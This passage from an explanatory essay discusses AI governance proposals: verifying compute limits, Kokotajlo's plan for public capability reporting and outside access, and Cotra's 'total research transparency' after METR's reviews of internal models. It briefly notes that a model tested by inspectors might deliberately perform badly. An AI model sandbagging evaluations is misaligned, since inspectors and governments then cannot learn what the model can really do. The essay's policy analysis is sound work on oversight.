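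Baker and colleagues count these three technical methods as separate layers and add three that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The human layers could work with fairly little preparation, though how well depends on how many insiders know and how loyal they are. The technical layers would probably be easy to get around until researchers solved a long list of problems, and many of the devices don't exist yet. Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort, which would include installing special hardware and building a data centre that both sides had inspected.

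Harack and colleagues deliberately made their estimate hard to satisfy, assuming that developers can split training across many small sites with little loss and that methods may improve quickly. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. Five years is also longer than most takeoffs that people now worry about.

Even a finished verification system would inform governments, not the public. It would show whether a state had broken a particular rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Inspectors would have to test a model to learn what it could do, and the model might deliberately perform badly. Harack and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem in evaluation.

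### Proposals to shorten the lag

Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project would rather make companies publicly report their internal capabilities. He suggests that once a company reaches an agreed score on certain benchmarks, it should publish its best internal results on all the measures that matter. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally, and publish an up-to-date explanation of why it believes it is not endangering people. Employees could criticise that explanation in public without asking permission. He would start with voluntary promises and then turn them into regulation.

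A company could avoid the benchmark trigger by not running the tests or by running them badly. Assessors with access like METR's at Anthropic could check for that, so the two ideas work better together.

Kokotajlo accepts that his plan would let some bad actors learn things sooner, but he thinks people exaggerate the harm. He argues that China's government would probably already know through spying, and that a company's safety arguments would not help anyone build a model faster. In return, he expects the plan to put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into studying the models for signs of danger.

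Kokotajlo's answer is fairly convincing about test scores. A score shows that something is possible but not how to do it, though a rumour about two mathematics problems was enough for OpenAI to start working on one of them. His answer is weaker about access. A criminal group is much less likely than the Chinese state to have spies in a laboratory, and Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of what such users might do with it. Ten thousand outside accounts would also give rivals more chances to distil the model. The monitoring he proposes would lower both risks, and he would keep the model's weights secret, but he doesn't estimate how much risk would remain.

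Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's assessments, considers a more radical idea on her blog Planned Obsolescence: "total research transparency", part of the AI Futures Project's plan for a deal between the United States and China. Everyone would be able to see almost anything that any AI researcher could see, including training code and experimental results, and to run the experiments themselves. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

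Cotra is drawn to this because of how METR studied four companies' internal models in early 2026. METR could ask only questions with an obvious connection to the risk that models would escape control. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training in detail, so it had little chance of discovering a problem nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of Cotra's compared the exercise to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

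For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared, because the companies still had to decide what to redact. Wider discussion began only after the redactions, and it quickly raised considerations that the small group had missed. In a related exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks testing a company from inside and had to avoid revealing anything in meetings with his own manager. With total transparency, outside scientists could have joined the discussion from the first day, and if a company broke an agreed rule, its competitors' researchers would see it.

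She acknowledges that total transparency would cause companies to lose nearly all of their valuable trade secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. Anthropic gives milder versions of the same objections for its own partial secrecy. Infobae reports its view that some safety information could help malicious people and that details of its compute and training are commercially sensitive. Total transparency would also help any covert project, which could read everyone else's methods.

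Cotra expects the world will probably have to settle for something more limited, built on outside auditors, and she especially favors more embedded assessments. These would burden the companies much less, since only a handful of people would see the sensitive material. But the public would depend on what those people could see and what the companies let them publish.
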